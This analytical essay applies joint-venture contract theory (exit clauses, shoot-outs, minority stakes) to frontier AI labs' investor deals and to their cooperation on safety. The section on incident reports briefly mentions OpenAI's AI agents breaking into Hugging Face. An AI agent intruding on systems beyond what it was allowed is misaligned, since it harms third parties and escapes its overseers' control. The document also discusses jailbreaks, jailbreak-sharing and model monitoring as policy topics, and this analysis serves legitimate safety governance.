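| Right of first refusal | Match an outsider's offer for another owner's shares | An unwelcome new partner |
| Put option | Make another owner buy its shares | Exploitation of an owner that cannot leave |
| Call option | Buy another owner's shares | An owner that demands too much for shares the buyer needs |
| Drag-along right | Make the other owners join a sale to an outsider | An owner that holds out for more than its share of the price |
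| Tag-along right | Join another owner's sale on the same terms | A buyer that exploits the remaining owners |
| Catch-up clause | Claim part of the profit if a buyer that used a call option later resells | A purchase timed just before a lucrative sale |

*An Analysis of Shareholder Agreements* (Chemla, Habib and Ljungqvist, 2007) argues that these clauses protect the owners' early investments by limiting the kind of later bargaining that discouraged the chef in the yacht example.

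In their model, one owner may be able to enrich itself at the venture's expense, for example by using the venture's know-how to compete with it. Suppose A and B each own half of a venture worth 100. A could take know-how that is worth 14 to it, which would reduce the venture's value by 20. A would bear only 10 of that loss, so it would gain 4. If A owned 75%, it would bear 15 of the loss, more than the know-how is worth to it, and would not take it. B should therefore sell A another 25% of the shares.

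A can use the threat to get those shares cheaply. If the two fail to agree, A ends up with 54 (40 + 14) and B with 40. Preventing the damage saves 6, and if they split that equally, A gets 57 and B gets 43. A put option protects B by letting B make A buy the quarter at its fair value of 25, which leaves each with 50. Giving A a call option at the same price would not help B, because A would ignore it and bargain instead.

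This remedy fails if A gains more from the know-how than the venture loses, because no shareholding would then deter A. Chemla and colleagues rule this case out by assumption, but it could easily arise between competitors, since a parent's own business may be many times larger than the venture.

Put options carry risks for the owner that may have to buy. General Motors owned 20% of Fiat Auto, and Fiat could make General Motors buy the other 80% at any time from 42 months to nine years after signing. If they could not agree on a price, between two and four investment banks would set it. Chemla and colleagues explain the option by noting that Fiat would probably want to sell only when it was too weak to bargain well. Fiat Auto did run into trouble. General Motors disputed that the option was still valid, but in 2005 it paid Fiat $2 billion to cancel the option.

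Research ventures are particularly hard to value. Landeo and Spier (2013) point out that a closely held business may depend on its owners' skills, relationships and unwritten knowledge, little of which appears in its accounts. An outside valuer could therefore badly misjudge the value of a small research team.

Equal owners also need a procedure for deadlock, because neither can outvote the other. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Decision Making in 50:50 Joint Ventures* (2020) found that 17% of the agreements it reviewed provided for non-binding mediation. About 43% had solutions for particular disputes, such as carrying over last year's budget or letting one partner fund a project alone. Only 27% allowed an owner to leave or end the venture after a sustained deadlock.

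### The Texas shoot-out

A buy-sell clause, often called a Texas shoot-out, determines which owner leaves and at what price. One owner names a price, and the other must either buy or sell at that price.

Suppose A and B each own half of a venture that would be worth 100 to A as sole owner and 60 to B. While they share it, it is worth 60, or 30 each. If A names a price *p* for a half, B gets *p* by selling and 60 − *p* by buying, so B sells if *p* is above 30. If A knows this, it names 31. A then owns the whole venture and has paid 31, so it ends up with 69 and B with 31. The break-up creates a gain of 40, and A gets 39 of it.

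The American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the risk of having to buy or sell "keeps the first mover honest". Here that risk only makes A name a price that reflects what the venture is worth to B. A's better information helps it whichever owner names the price. If B named the price and knew A's valuation, B could ask for 49, and A would buy. But if B thought the venture was worth 60 to A as well, B would name 30, and A would buy at that price instead.

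The clause can be much harsher if B is short of cash. If B can raise only 10, A can name a price of 11. B would like to buy at that price but can't, so it has to sell its half, which was worth 30 before the break-up, for 11. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010), in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy*, therefore advise caution where the owners' finances are unequal. An agreement can give the owner who receives the offer time to raise money (practitioners consider 30 to 60 days reasonable), let the buyer pay in instalments, or set a minimum price.

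A put option has the opposite weakness, since the partner that must buy may lack the money. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2002) suggests letting the buyer pay with a promissory note, but the departing owner then depends on its former partner's solvency.

### When partners can part efficiently

A shoot-out can also give the venture to the partner that values it less. Suppose A still values it at 100 but knows only that B's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A expects to be the buyer, so it gains from a low price and does best by naming 37.5 for a half share. If B's valuation is 85, B will buy, although the venture is worth 15 more to A.

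Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied when a procedure can always give the asset to the partner that values it most, while letting every partner expect to do at least as well as by keeping its share. No procedure can guarantee both if one party owns everything, because a sole owner can only sell and so always has reason to exaggerate its valuation. A partner with an equal share does not know whether it will buy or sell, so exaggerating might make it overpay and understating might make it sell for too little.

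Equal partners can therefore always dissolve their venture efficiently in this model, and unequal partners can if no share is too large. When valuations are spread evenly over a range, two partners can do so if neither owns more than 79%. Adding partners weakens the residual claim, but it increases the percentage of possible share divisions that allow efficient dissolution, from 58% with two partners to 93% with four and 99% with six.

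Cramton and colleagues designed an auction that achieves this. Each partner submits a sealed bid, the highest bidder gets the asset, and each pays its own bid minus the average of the others' bids. If three equal partners bid 30, 24 and 12, the first pays 12 and gets the asset, the second pays 3, and the third receives 15. The auction is worthwhile on average for every partner that enters it, but the second partner's board might find it hard to explain to shareholders why the company lost its share and also had to pay.

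The result also assumes that learning one partner's valuation would not change the others' estimates of what the asset is worth to them. This rarely holds for research, because if one lab knows a method will fail, that knowledge matters to every other owner. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys models with valuations linked in this way and finds that unequal information then becomes a major obstacle to an efficient break-up. Equal shares alone would therefore not solve a safety venture's exit problem.

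### Why owners avoid the shoot-out

All 33 members of an American real estate association who answered a survey said they put shoot-out clauses in their agreements, but 82% said the clauses were rarely or never used. Perhaps few of their partners wanted to leave. Another explanation, from Brooks and colleagues, is that making an ordinary offer can be more profitable than using the clause.

Suppose the venture would be worth 100 to either owner alone but is worth only 60 while they share it. If A used the shoot-out, it would have to name a price of about 50 for a half share, and the owners would split the gain equally. If A instead offers 31 for B's half, and B's only alternative is to keep a joint stake worth 30, B may accept, leaving A with 69. But B may also refuse, particularly if it suspects that A knows something about the venture's value, and then both stay in a partnership that neither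 wants.

Brooks and colleagues tested this with 116 students, who played in pairs as equal owners of an asset. The asset was worth either 150 or 400, and sole ownership added 100. When both players knew the value, more than 90% of offers were ordinary offers, and 15% of pairs remained co-owners. When the value was high and only the player receiving the offer knew it, 51% of pairs remained co-owners. A compulsory shoot-out would have separated every pair. Brooks and colleagues therefore see a case for making the clause compulsory, provided the owners have similar abilities and finances.

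Their model predicts that an owner who is both better informed and better able to run the business, like A in the first example, will instead prefer the shoot-out to an ordinary offer. An optional clause may therefore be used mainly when it favours the stronger side.

A stronger partner can also try to avoid the clause by buying the other partner. Carlsberg and Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned a brewing business in Russia under an agreement with a shoot-out clause. Carlsberg wanted full control, and it joined Heineken in a bid for the whole of Scottish & Newcastle instead of naming a price for the venture. Scottish & Newcastle began arbitration, claiming that this breached the agreement, but accepted the takeover in 2008. Exit terms therefore need to cover a change in a parent company's ownership as well as a sale of the venture's shares.

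### How ventures end

Exit from a joint venture is likely. The median venture lasts ten years, and most end with one partner buying out the others, according to *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements*, a guide by the consultancy Ankura.

*Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (Kogut, 1991) explains such buyouts by treating a joint venture as an option. A firm pays part of the cost of entering an uncertain market and buys the rest of the venture if the market turns out well. Among 92 American manufacturing ventures, unexpected market growth made a buyout more likely, but unexpectedly weak sales did not make dissolution more likely. The option theory predicts both results, since a firm can wait through a bad year at little cost but has reason to buy before a growing venture becomes more expensive.

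A partner that hopes to buy out the other wants the venture to succeed, but it also gains if good results arrive after the purchase, so it may delay promising work. Ankura's *Running for the Exits* observes that a "natural buyer" tends to emerge because one partner has more money or learns faster than the other. The likely seller should therefore negotiate its exit terms before signing, when its bargaining position may be strongest.

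In Chief Executive's *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, Kogut reports that ventures were less likely to dissolve when the partners had other business agreements, which a break-up could have damaged. His 1989 paper, *The Stability of Joint Ventures*, adds that rivalry between the partners can undo this effect of reciprocity. *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, a study of electronics ventures, found that ventures were less likely to survive when the partners competed outside them. Frontier AI labs compete in nearly everything they sell, so labs that form a joint venture for safety work should expect to need its exit terms.

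Partners can also renegotiate instead of leaving. Jeffrey Reuer and Africa Ariño, in *Governance Changes in Strategic Alliances*, found that partners had renegotiated a fifth of the alliances in their survey of Spanish firms. Alliances with stricter contractual safeguards were less likely to be renegotiated (coefficient −2.48, standard error 1.05). Such contracts may have left less to correct or been harder to reopen. A change in the market had no clear effect (0.78, standard error 0.59), but the final analysis covers only 71 alliances and could easily have missed a real effect.

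*The Trap of Continual Ownership Change in International Equity Joint Ventures* argues that partners sometimes respond to disappointing results by repeatedly renegotiating control, and that this can send a venture into decline.

### What partners can divide when the asset is knowledge

Owners leaving a joint venture can divide its cash and sell its machines, but they cannot return what they have learned. Kogut advises firms to assume from the start that technology will leak. A firm should charge for the technology it can price, as part of its contribution to the venture, and withhold any it considers priceless.

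Knowledge the seller keeps changes the price in a shoot-out. In the first example, suppose B could sell its half and still use know-how worth 20 to it. B would then sell if *p* + 20 exceeded 60 − *p*, so A could name 21 instead of 31. A can adjust the price for what B keeps only if A knows what B's engineers have learned and whether B will use it.

Patents are easier to allocate, although joint ownership can surprise the owners. Unless they agree otherwise, American law lets each co-owner use the patent without paying the others, and a co-owner can usually sue an infringer only if the rest join the suit. A venture can avoid both problems by owning the patents itself and licensing them to its parents.

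The parents have to decide which licences survive an exit. A departing AI lab might keep the right to use everything a safety venture had produced by the day it left, but get no rights to later work. The licence should specify whether the lab may use the methods only for safety work, and whether a company that buys the lab acquires the same rights. A free, permanent licence would let a lab join, wait for the main results and leave, while one that ends on exit gives the lab a strong reason to stay, because it would otherwise have to rebuild its safeguards without the venture's methods.

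The right to use shared safeguards would be a poor hostage for a safety venture. If a lab lost that right and its models became less safe, its users and the public would bear part of the loss, so the remaining labs might not want to enforce the penalty. A cash deposit or access to future research would be a better hostage, since a lab could forfeit either without switching off a safeguard.

Escrow protects the labs that stay in the venture by preserving their access to its code, data and instructions. An independent agent holds copies and releases them if an agreed event occurs, such as the departure of the lab that runs the shared test system. The agent should periodically check that someone else can rebuild the system from these copies. Escrow does not stop a departing lab from misusing its own copy.

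Publishing the joint results removes much of the problem of dividing them when a lab leaves or the venture ends, because everyone may use them. The labs could agree in advance to publish results within six months unless disclosure would help attackers. They would have to file any patent applications first, since publication destroys the right to a patent in many countries. But publication also weakens the incentive to stay and contribute, because a lab loses little by leaving if it can still read the results.

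Some knowledge will remain confidential, so the partners need duties that outlast the venture. Reuer and Ariño's list of contractual safeguards includes a ban on using proprietary information after an agreement ends. Such a ban is easier to apply to documents than to a model. A lab can delete a file of test cases, but if it has trained a model on them, it may be unable to remove their influence without retraining.

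Researchers on loan from their employers also complicate a partner's exit. Suppose a lab gives notice while six researchers it lent to a safety venture are halfway through building a monitor for AI agents. The lab's employment contracts may give it the rights to their inventions, so the venture needs its own written assignment of those rights from each researcher from the first day.

The wording of an assignment clause can determine who owns an invention. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a Stanford researcher had promised the university that he would "agree to assign" his inventions. While learning a technique at the company Cetus, he signed a form stating that he would "hereby assign" inventions that resulted from his access there. The assignment to Cetus took effect immediately, but Stanford had only a promise of future assignment, so it lost its claim to sole ownership.

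The venture also needs time to take over unfinished work. It could require six months' notice, during which the researchers would document what they had built but see no new confidential material from the other labs. The venture could also offer the researchers permanent jobs, if the lab had agreed in advance not to object. The lab could promise not to put returning staff on directly competing projects for a time, although the other labs would have little means of checking this.

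## Minority stakes of large technology companies in AI labs

Partners can avoid the cost of setting up and dissolving a joint venture if one takes a minority stake in the other. Gulati and Singh ranked minority stakes between contracts and joint ventures in hierarchical control. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each own part of Anthropic. All three investors supply these labs with computing power and sell AI models of their own, so they are both the labs' partners and their rivals.

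### What a stake adds to a contract

The holder of a minority stake shares in the partner's gains and may also negotiate access to the partner's accounts, a seat on its board, or a veto over decisions such as a sale of the company.

A minority stake does not create common management, so nobody has the authority over the joint work that a joint venture's general manager would have. It also gives a financial incentive only to the investor, whose shares lose value if it harms the lab. The lab owns no part of the investor, so it bears none of the investor's losses if it neglects their joint work. The partners could make the incentive mutual by holding shares in each other. The chip maker AMD did something similar in October 2025, when it gave its customer OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns partly by installing AMD's chips.

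A stake is also a weak restraint on ordinary rivalry. Without a hostage, the earlier condition for keeping a promise becomes *G* ≤ *sD*. An investor that owns a quarter of a lab is deterred only from acts that cost the lab at least four times what the investor gains. For an investor with 14.6%, the multiple is about seven. When an investor wins a customer from the lab, the investor's gain may be about as large as the lab's loss, so the stake will not deter it from competing for that customer. The stake could deter the investor from cutting off the lab's computing power, because this could cost the lab far more than the investor gained.

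### Microsoft and OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. Excluding the effect of OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft had held 32.5%. According to Microsoft's annual report, by June 2026 the stake had fallen to about 25% and Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had promised.

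Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it little formal control. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on the board in July 2024, and OpenAI's reorganisation gave the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation the power to appoint the directors.

Microsoft's contractual rights were much stronger, but it has given up many of them. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it kept only a right of first refusal over new capacity. In October it gave up that right too, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Azure. Both terms were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

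This condition was risky because partners can easily disagree about whether a system counts as AGI, and OpenAI could have freed itself from obligations by declaring AGI early. The October agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. An amendment announced six months later relied on dates instead (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud, though they will normally ship first on Azure.

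The licence creates a serious appropriation hazard. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights cover model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Its rights to confidential research methods end sooner, in 2030 or when the panel verifies AGI, whichever comes first. The agreement also left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to thresholds on computing power. But the companies set these thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models, so the limits probably restrained Microsoft little at first.

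A minority stake would not reliably deter a technology company from profiting at an AI lab's expense. Suppose Microsoft could gain 40 by using OpenAI's methods to win business, and OpenAI would lose 60 as a result. With a 25% stake, Microsoft would bear 15 of that loss and still come out 25 ahead.

The stake may also have helped by making the contract easier to change. If OpenAI earns an extra 100 by selling through Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's shares gain about 25, so Microsoft can accept some lost sales at Azure. An exclusive supplier without shares would have had less reason to agree. However, Microsoft also received a large purchase commitment and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and these terms may have mattered more.

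### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Anthropic gives its large corporate investors a residual claim but almost no control. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, describes a class of shares, Class N, held mainly by "strategic business partners". These shares have the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. They generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

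The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company formed by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google cannot do so with Class N shares.

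Before Anthropic listed, Google owned roughly 14% of it but had no voting control, board seat or board observer, according to the investment platform Allocations, which cites court documents from early 2025. When Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Google's shareholding included about $10 billion of new non-voting stock.

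Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans that it can exchange for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, but their terms allow conversion only while Amazon owns no more than 12%. Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the listing, but it could have, so the cap does not by itself protect Anthropic from a larger Amazon stake. Google's agreement also has an ownership threshold. If Google's latest purchase had taken it over the threshold, it would have received fewer shares and put the rest of the money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

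The three deals compare as follows.

| | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic | Google in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in 2026 | About 25% (June) | 14.6% (November) | 13.4% (November) |
| Cash invested | $11.9 billion | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Who chooses the directors | OpenAI Foundation | Mainly the trust and founders | Mainly the trust and founders |
| Lab's cloud commitment | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
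| Access to the lab's models | Licence to models and products through 2032 | Sells Claude for a fee | Sells Claude for a fee |
| Exclusivity | Ended in April 2026, though products normally ship first on Azure | None: Claude is on all three major clouds | None: Claude is on all three major clouds |

### Which safeguard matters most

The purchase commitments are several times larger than the investments. Anthropic must spend about six times as much with Amazon as Amazon has invested in it, and nearly four times as much with Google as Google has invested. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment is 21 times what Microsoft had paid in by June 2026. The commitments indicate how much business each investor expects from its lab, but they are not directly comparable to the investments because a cloud company has to spend heavily to provide the computing power it sells.

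Anthropic owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. This protects the supplier from hold-up, since a lab cannot order a data centre and then demand a lower price by threatening to leave it empty. The lab also has some protection, because it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

Investments in chips and data centres would themselves act as hostages if they were useful only to one partner. Anthropic has avoided depending on a single supplier by running Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and it manages this capacity as "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Cloud companies can also rent most of their data centres to other customers while computing power is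 scarce. If demand fell, the assets would become stronger hostages because neither side could easily replace the other.

Contract terms therefore provided most of the protection in all three deals. These were the licence and OpenAI's purchases in Microsoft's deal, and mainly the minimum payments in Amazon's and Google's. Equity was probably most useful for discouraging drastic acts, such as cutting off a lab's computing power. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would have cost Amazon about $16 billion and Google about $15 billion.

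The listing may weaken even this restraint, because Amazon and Google can now sell shares to outsiders more easily, subject to any lock-up. Selling such a large stake would probably lower the share price, but the companies would lose far less than if they had to abandon it.

### Competing and leaving

The stakes did not stop either side from competing with the other. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants for Claude, and Amazon sells its own Nova models. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's cloud. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI also expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, according to index.vn. Amazon is set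 to own part of both labs, as Microsoft already does.

None of the partners has left altogether. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about twice what it had invested in total. It took in another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of its revenue (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Anthropic depends on its investors for sales as well as chips. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. The prospect of future business on this scale is enough to explain why the partners stay together, whether or not one holds shares in the other.

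These deals cannot show how the companies would have behaved without the stakes. Amazon might have pushed Nova harder, or Microsoft might have refused to release OpenAI from its exclusive terms. But if the first stake was meant to bind both sides to the partnership, the theory does not easily explain why investors also took shares in their partner's main rival.

### What regulators found

Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the three partnerships using internal documents that the agency had compelled the companies to provide. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. According to the FTC's announcement, the staff found that the investors had acquired equity and revenue-sharing rights, as well as certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs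 adds that the deals required the labs to spend large sums on their investors' cloud services and involved sharing important resources and information.

The staff thought the partnerships could harm competition by affecting other developers' access to computing power and engineers, making it costlier for the labs to switch suppliers, or giving the investors sensitive information that others lacked. The last two also expose a lab to opportunism, the second through hold-up and the third through leaks.

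Anthropic warns in its filing that cloud providers might put their own computing needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's, and might use what they learn about its operations to compete with it. The providers can also see the prices and commercial terms of sales made through their platforms. Withholding voting rights from Amazon and Google does not prevent any of this, because they get the information as suppliers and sellers.

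The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships and found that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. Those rules apply only if a company acquires at least "material influence" over another and the deal meets certain size tests. In 2024, the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic and that Amazon's deal failed the size tests. In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of its commercial policy. These decisions did not establish that the partnerships were harmless to competition.

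### Finance or influence

The stakes may serve mainly to finance the labs and have little to do with guarding against opportunism. AI labs need enormous sums for computing power, and the companies that sell it have money to invest. Some of that money then returns to the investor as cloud revenue. Young biotechnology firms similarly raise capital by selling shares to larger partners.

The returns fit this explanation, since an investor looking for a profit would want them even without votes. Amazon and Google put about $51 billion into Anthropic and had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion when it listed. Amazon's notes from 2023 and 2024 convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), compared with a listing price of $83.

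The conditions on future funding are more mixed. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A financier might set such a condition to avoid backing a failing business. Amazon's conditions depend on computing capacity, which links its money more closely to the joint work. Either company can withhold money if a target is missed, without proving that Anthropic cheated, but the published contracts leave out the exact targets.

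Investors may also want influence. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC study when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The CMA's finding about Microsoft supports this explanation for OpenAI. The explanation is weaker for Anthropic, because Amazon and Google have more leverage over it as suppliers and sales channels than as shareholders. Financial reasons explain their stakes better than protection against opportunism does, although a stake bought for profit can still discourage its owner from ruining the lab.

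### Stakes between competing labs

If AI labs working together on safety bought shares in one another, each would bear part of any harm it did to the others. But such a stake penalises honest competition as much as cheating. Suppose lab A owns 20% of lab B. If A takes a customer worth 10 from B, A loses 2 through its shares. It loses the same 2 if it secretly copies one of B's methods and this costs B 10. Shares in a joint venture limited to safety research reduce this problem, because they lose value mainly when a parent harms the research.

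Competition authorities would object to cross-holdings for the same reason. Labs that owned much of each other would gain less by cutting prices or building better products. The US Clayton Act, which restricts acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, can apply even to minority stakes. It exempts shares bought solely as an investment, but labs would struggle to use this exemption if they had bought the shares to influence each other's conduct. Competition law treats joint research separately.

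Labs could instead copy some of the contract terms. Each could promise to contribute a minimum amount of money or computing power to shared safety work, whether or not it used the results. It would be easy to check whether a lab had kept this promise, but the promise would not ensure that the lab sent good researchers. Labs could also tie terms to fixed dates, as Microsoft and OpenAI have done, instead of to events they might dispute, such as the arrival of AGI.

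AI labs that share safety work would have to consider the rights that outside investors already hold. Suppose Anthropic showed OpenAI an unpublished method for making models safer, and OpenAI used it to train its next model. Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's models, so Anthropic would need an agreement on whether Microsoft could use the method too.

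## What frontier AI labs share on safety and what each could exploit

Competing AI labs already cooperate on safety, though not through a jointly owned company. Members of an industry body warn each other about flaws in their models, six companies have signed promises at the White House, and three labs plan to create a body to write common standards.

### The existing arrangements

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body that AI companies support. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. They may report weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a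 biological weapon.

The agreement addresses the appropriation hazard by limiting how members use shared information, but it does little to stop them from free riding by withholding their own. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describes sharing as voluntary. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, such as detecting threats, evaluating models and improving safeguards.

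Outsiders know little about how well it works. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the details of its implementation and use unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but gave no figures for each member's contribution.

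The White House promises are set out in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of control. Each company must monitor its models during training and use, and give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works. It must also bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the whole system.

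The companies accepted deadlines on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

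The Joint Commitment requires hardly any joint work. Each company makes promises only about its own technology, so it reveals few secrets to the others. The main risk is that a company will do the minimum while benefiting from the public trust that the others' efforts create.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to go further by setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan reported in late September that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The labs first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead without it.

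The labs' planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. Brokers that deal with the public must generally belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises FINRA itself. No law requires an AI lab to join the planned authority, and a lab that left could keep selling its models.

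| | Forum's sharing agreement | Joint Commitment | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| What binds them | Limits on the use of shared information; sharing itself is voluntary | A "morally binding" promise | Nothing yet: still a plan in September 2026 |
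| Penalty for a breach | None in the Forum's public descriptions | None announced | Powers still undefined in September 2026 |

Elon Musk signed the Joint Commitment for xAI, but the December deadlines list SpaceX instead of xAI. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in all three columns. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that made a broader pledge in December 2026, agreeing to the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development.

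### Five tasks with different hazards

A shared safety effort could include at least five tasks. The table applies the theory to each, so its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Task | What a lab exposes | Can partners see shirking? | Asset specificity | Interdependence | What a cheat gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and threat reports | Its own failures and weak points | Hardly | Low | Pooled | Others' warnings without the cost of reporting |
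| Common standards | Little, apart from hints about its models | Drafting yes, compliance only partly | Low | Reciprocal, then pooled | Favourable rules and unearned credit |
| Testing each other's models | A model's answers and weaknesses | Partly | Moderate | Sequential, or reciprocal with retesting | Training data and a rival's weaknesses |
| Research on published methods or small models | Unpublished ideas | Effort no, results often | Low | Pooled to reciprocal | Mainly its own researchers' time |
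| Research on frontier weights or internals | Weights, architecture and training methods | Hardly | High | Reciprocal | Technology that is costly to develop |

### Reports and standards

An incident report can embarrass the lab that files it, help attackers, or give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

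Shirking is hard to see because a lab that hides its incidents looks like one that has had none. Specificity is low because a lab needs staff and software to detect incidents whether or not it reports them to anyone else. The work is pooled, like the shared incident database described earlier.

Even a small gain from withholding flaws can undermine the system. Suppose each of six labs finds one flaw. Reporting it harms the lab by 3 units, through embarrassment and legal risk, and benefits each of the other five by 2. If all six report, each receives 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A lab that stays silent while the others report gains 10. The others could exclude it from the next round, making it forfeit a gain of 7, but this deters silence only if the chance of detection is at least 3/7, or about 43%.

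The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this kind of exchange from formal incident reporting, in which a company notifies a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. It warns that companies will limit what they tell each other if sharing could trigger a duty to report. By this reasoning, near misses are better suited to a voluntary channel. The argument is plausible, but it also suits companies that want fewer duties, and a voluntary channel makes it easier for companies to withhold information.

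Labs reveal less when they work on common standards. In November 2026, the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security experts use for software flaws. The scale takes into account what a jailbreak lets someone do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A lab can help design such a scale without showing anyone its training methods, but it may reveal roughly what its next model can do if it argues over where to set a danger threshold.

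When labs draft a shared safety standard, they can easily see who attends meetings and writes text, but they will struggle to check whether a partner later applies the standard honestly to an unreleased model. Each lab has to adapt its internal tests somewhat, but this investment is not tied to one partner, so asset specificity is low. The drafting is reciprocal because each lab's proposal changes what the others will accept, but once they agree, each can apply the standard alone.

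A large lab could shape shared standards to its advantage by pressing for expensive tests that it already runs and a smaller competitor cannot afford. It could also cheat by signing a standard, applying it loosely and taking the credit. A public body that knows the technology well can make both harder. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

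### Testing and research

Labs expose more when they test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The tester sees how the model answers difficult requests and where its safeguards fail. If the model is unreleased, the tester also learns what its competitor will soon sell. A dishonest tester could train its own model on the answers or use the weaknesses to win customers.

The tested lab can count the tests but cannot tell whether the tester kept its best methods for its own models. The tester may not know whether it received the version that customers will use. Specificity is moderate because the tester must adapt its tools to the other lab's system but can reuse much of the work. A single round of testing is sequential, but the work becomes reciprocal if the tested lab repairs the model and returns it for more testing.

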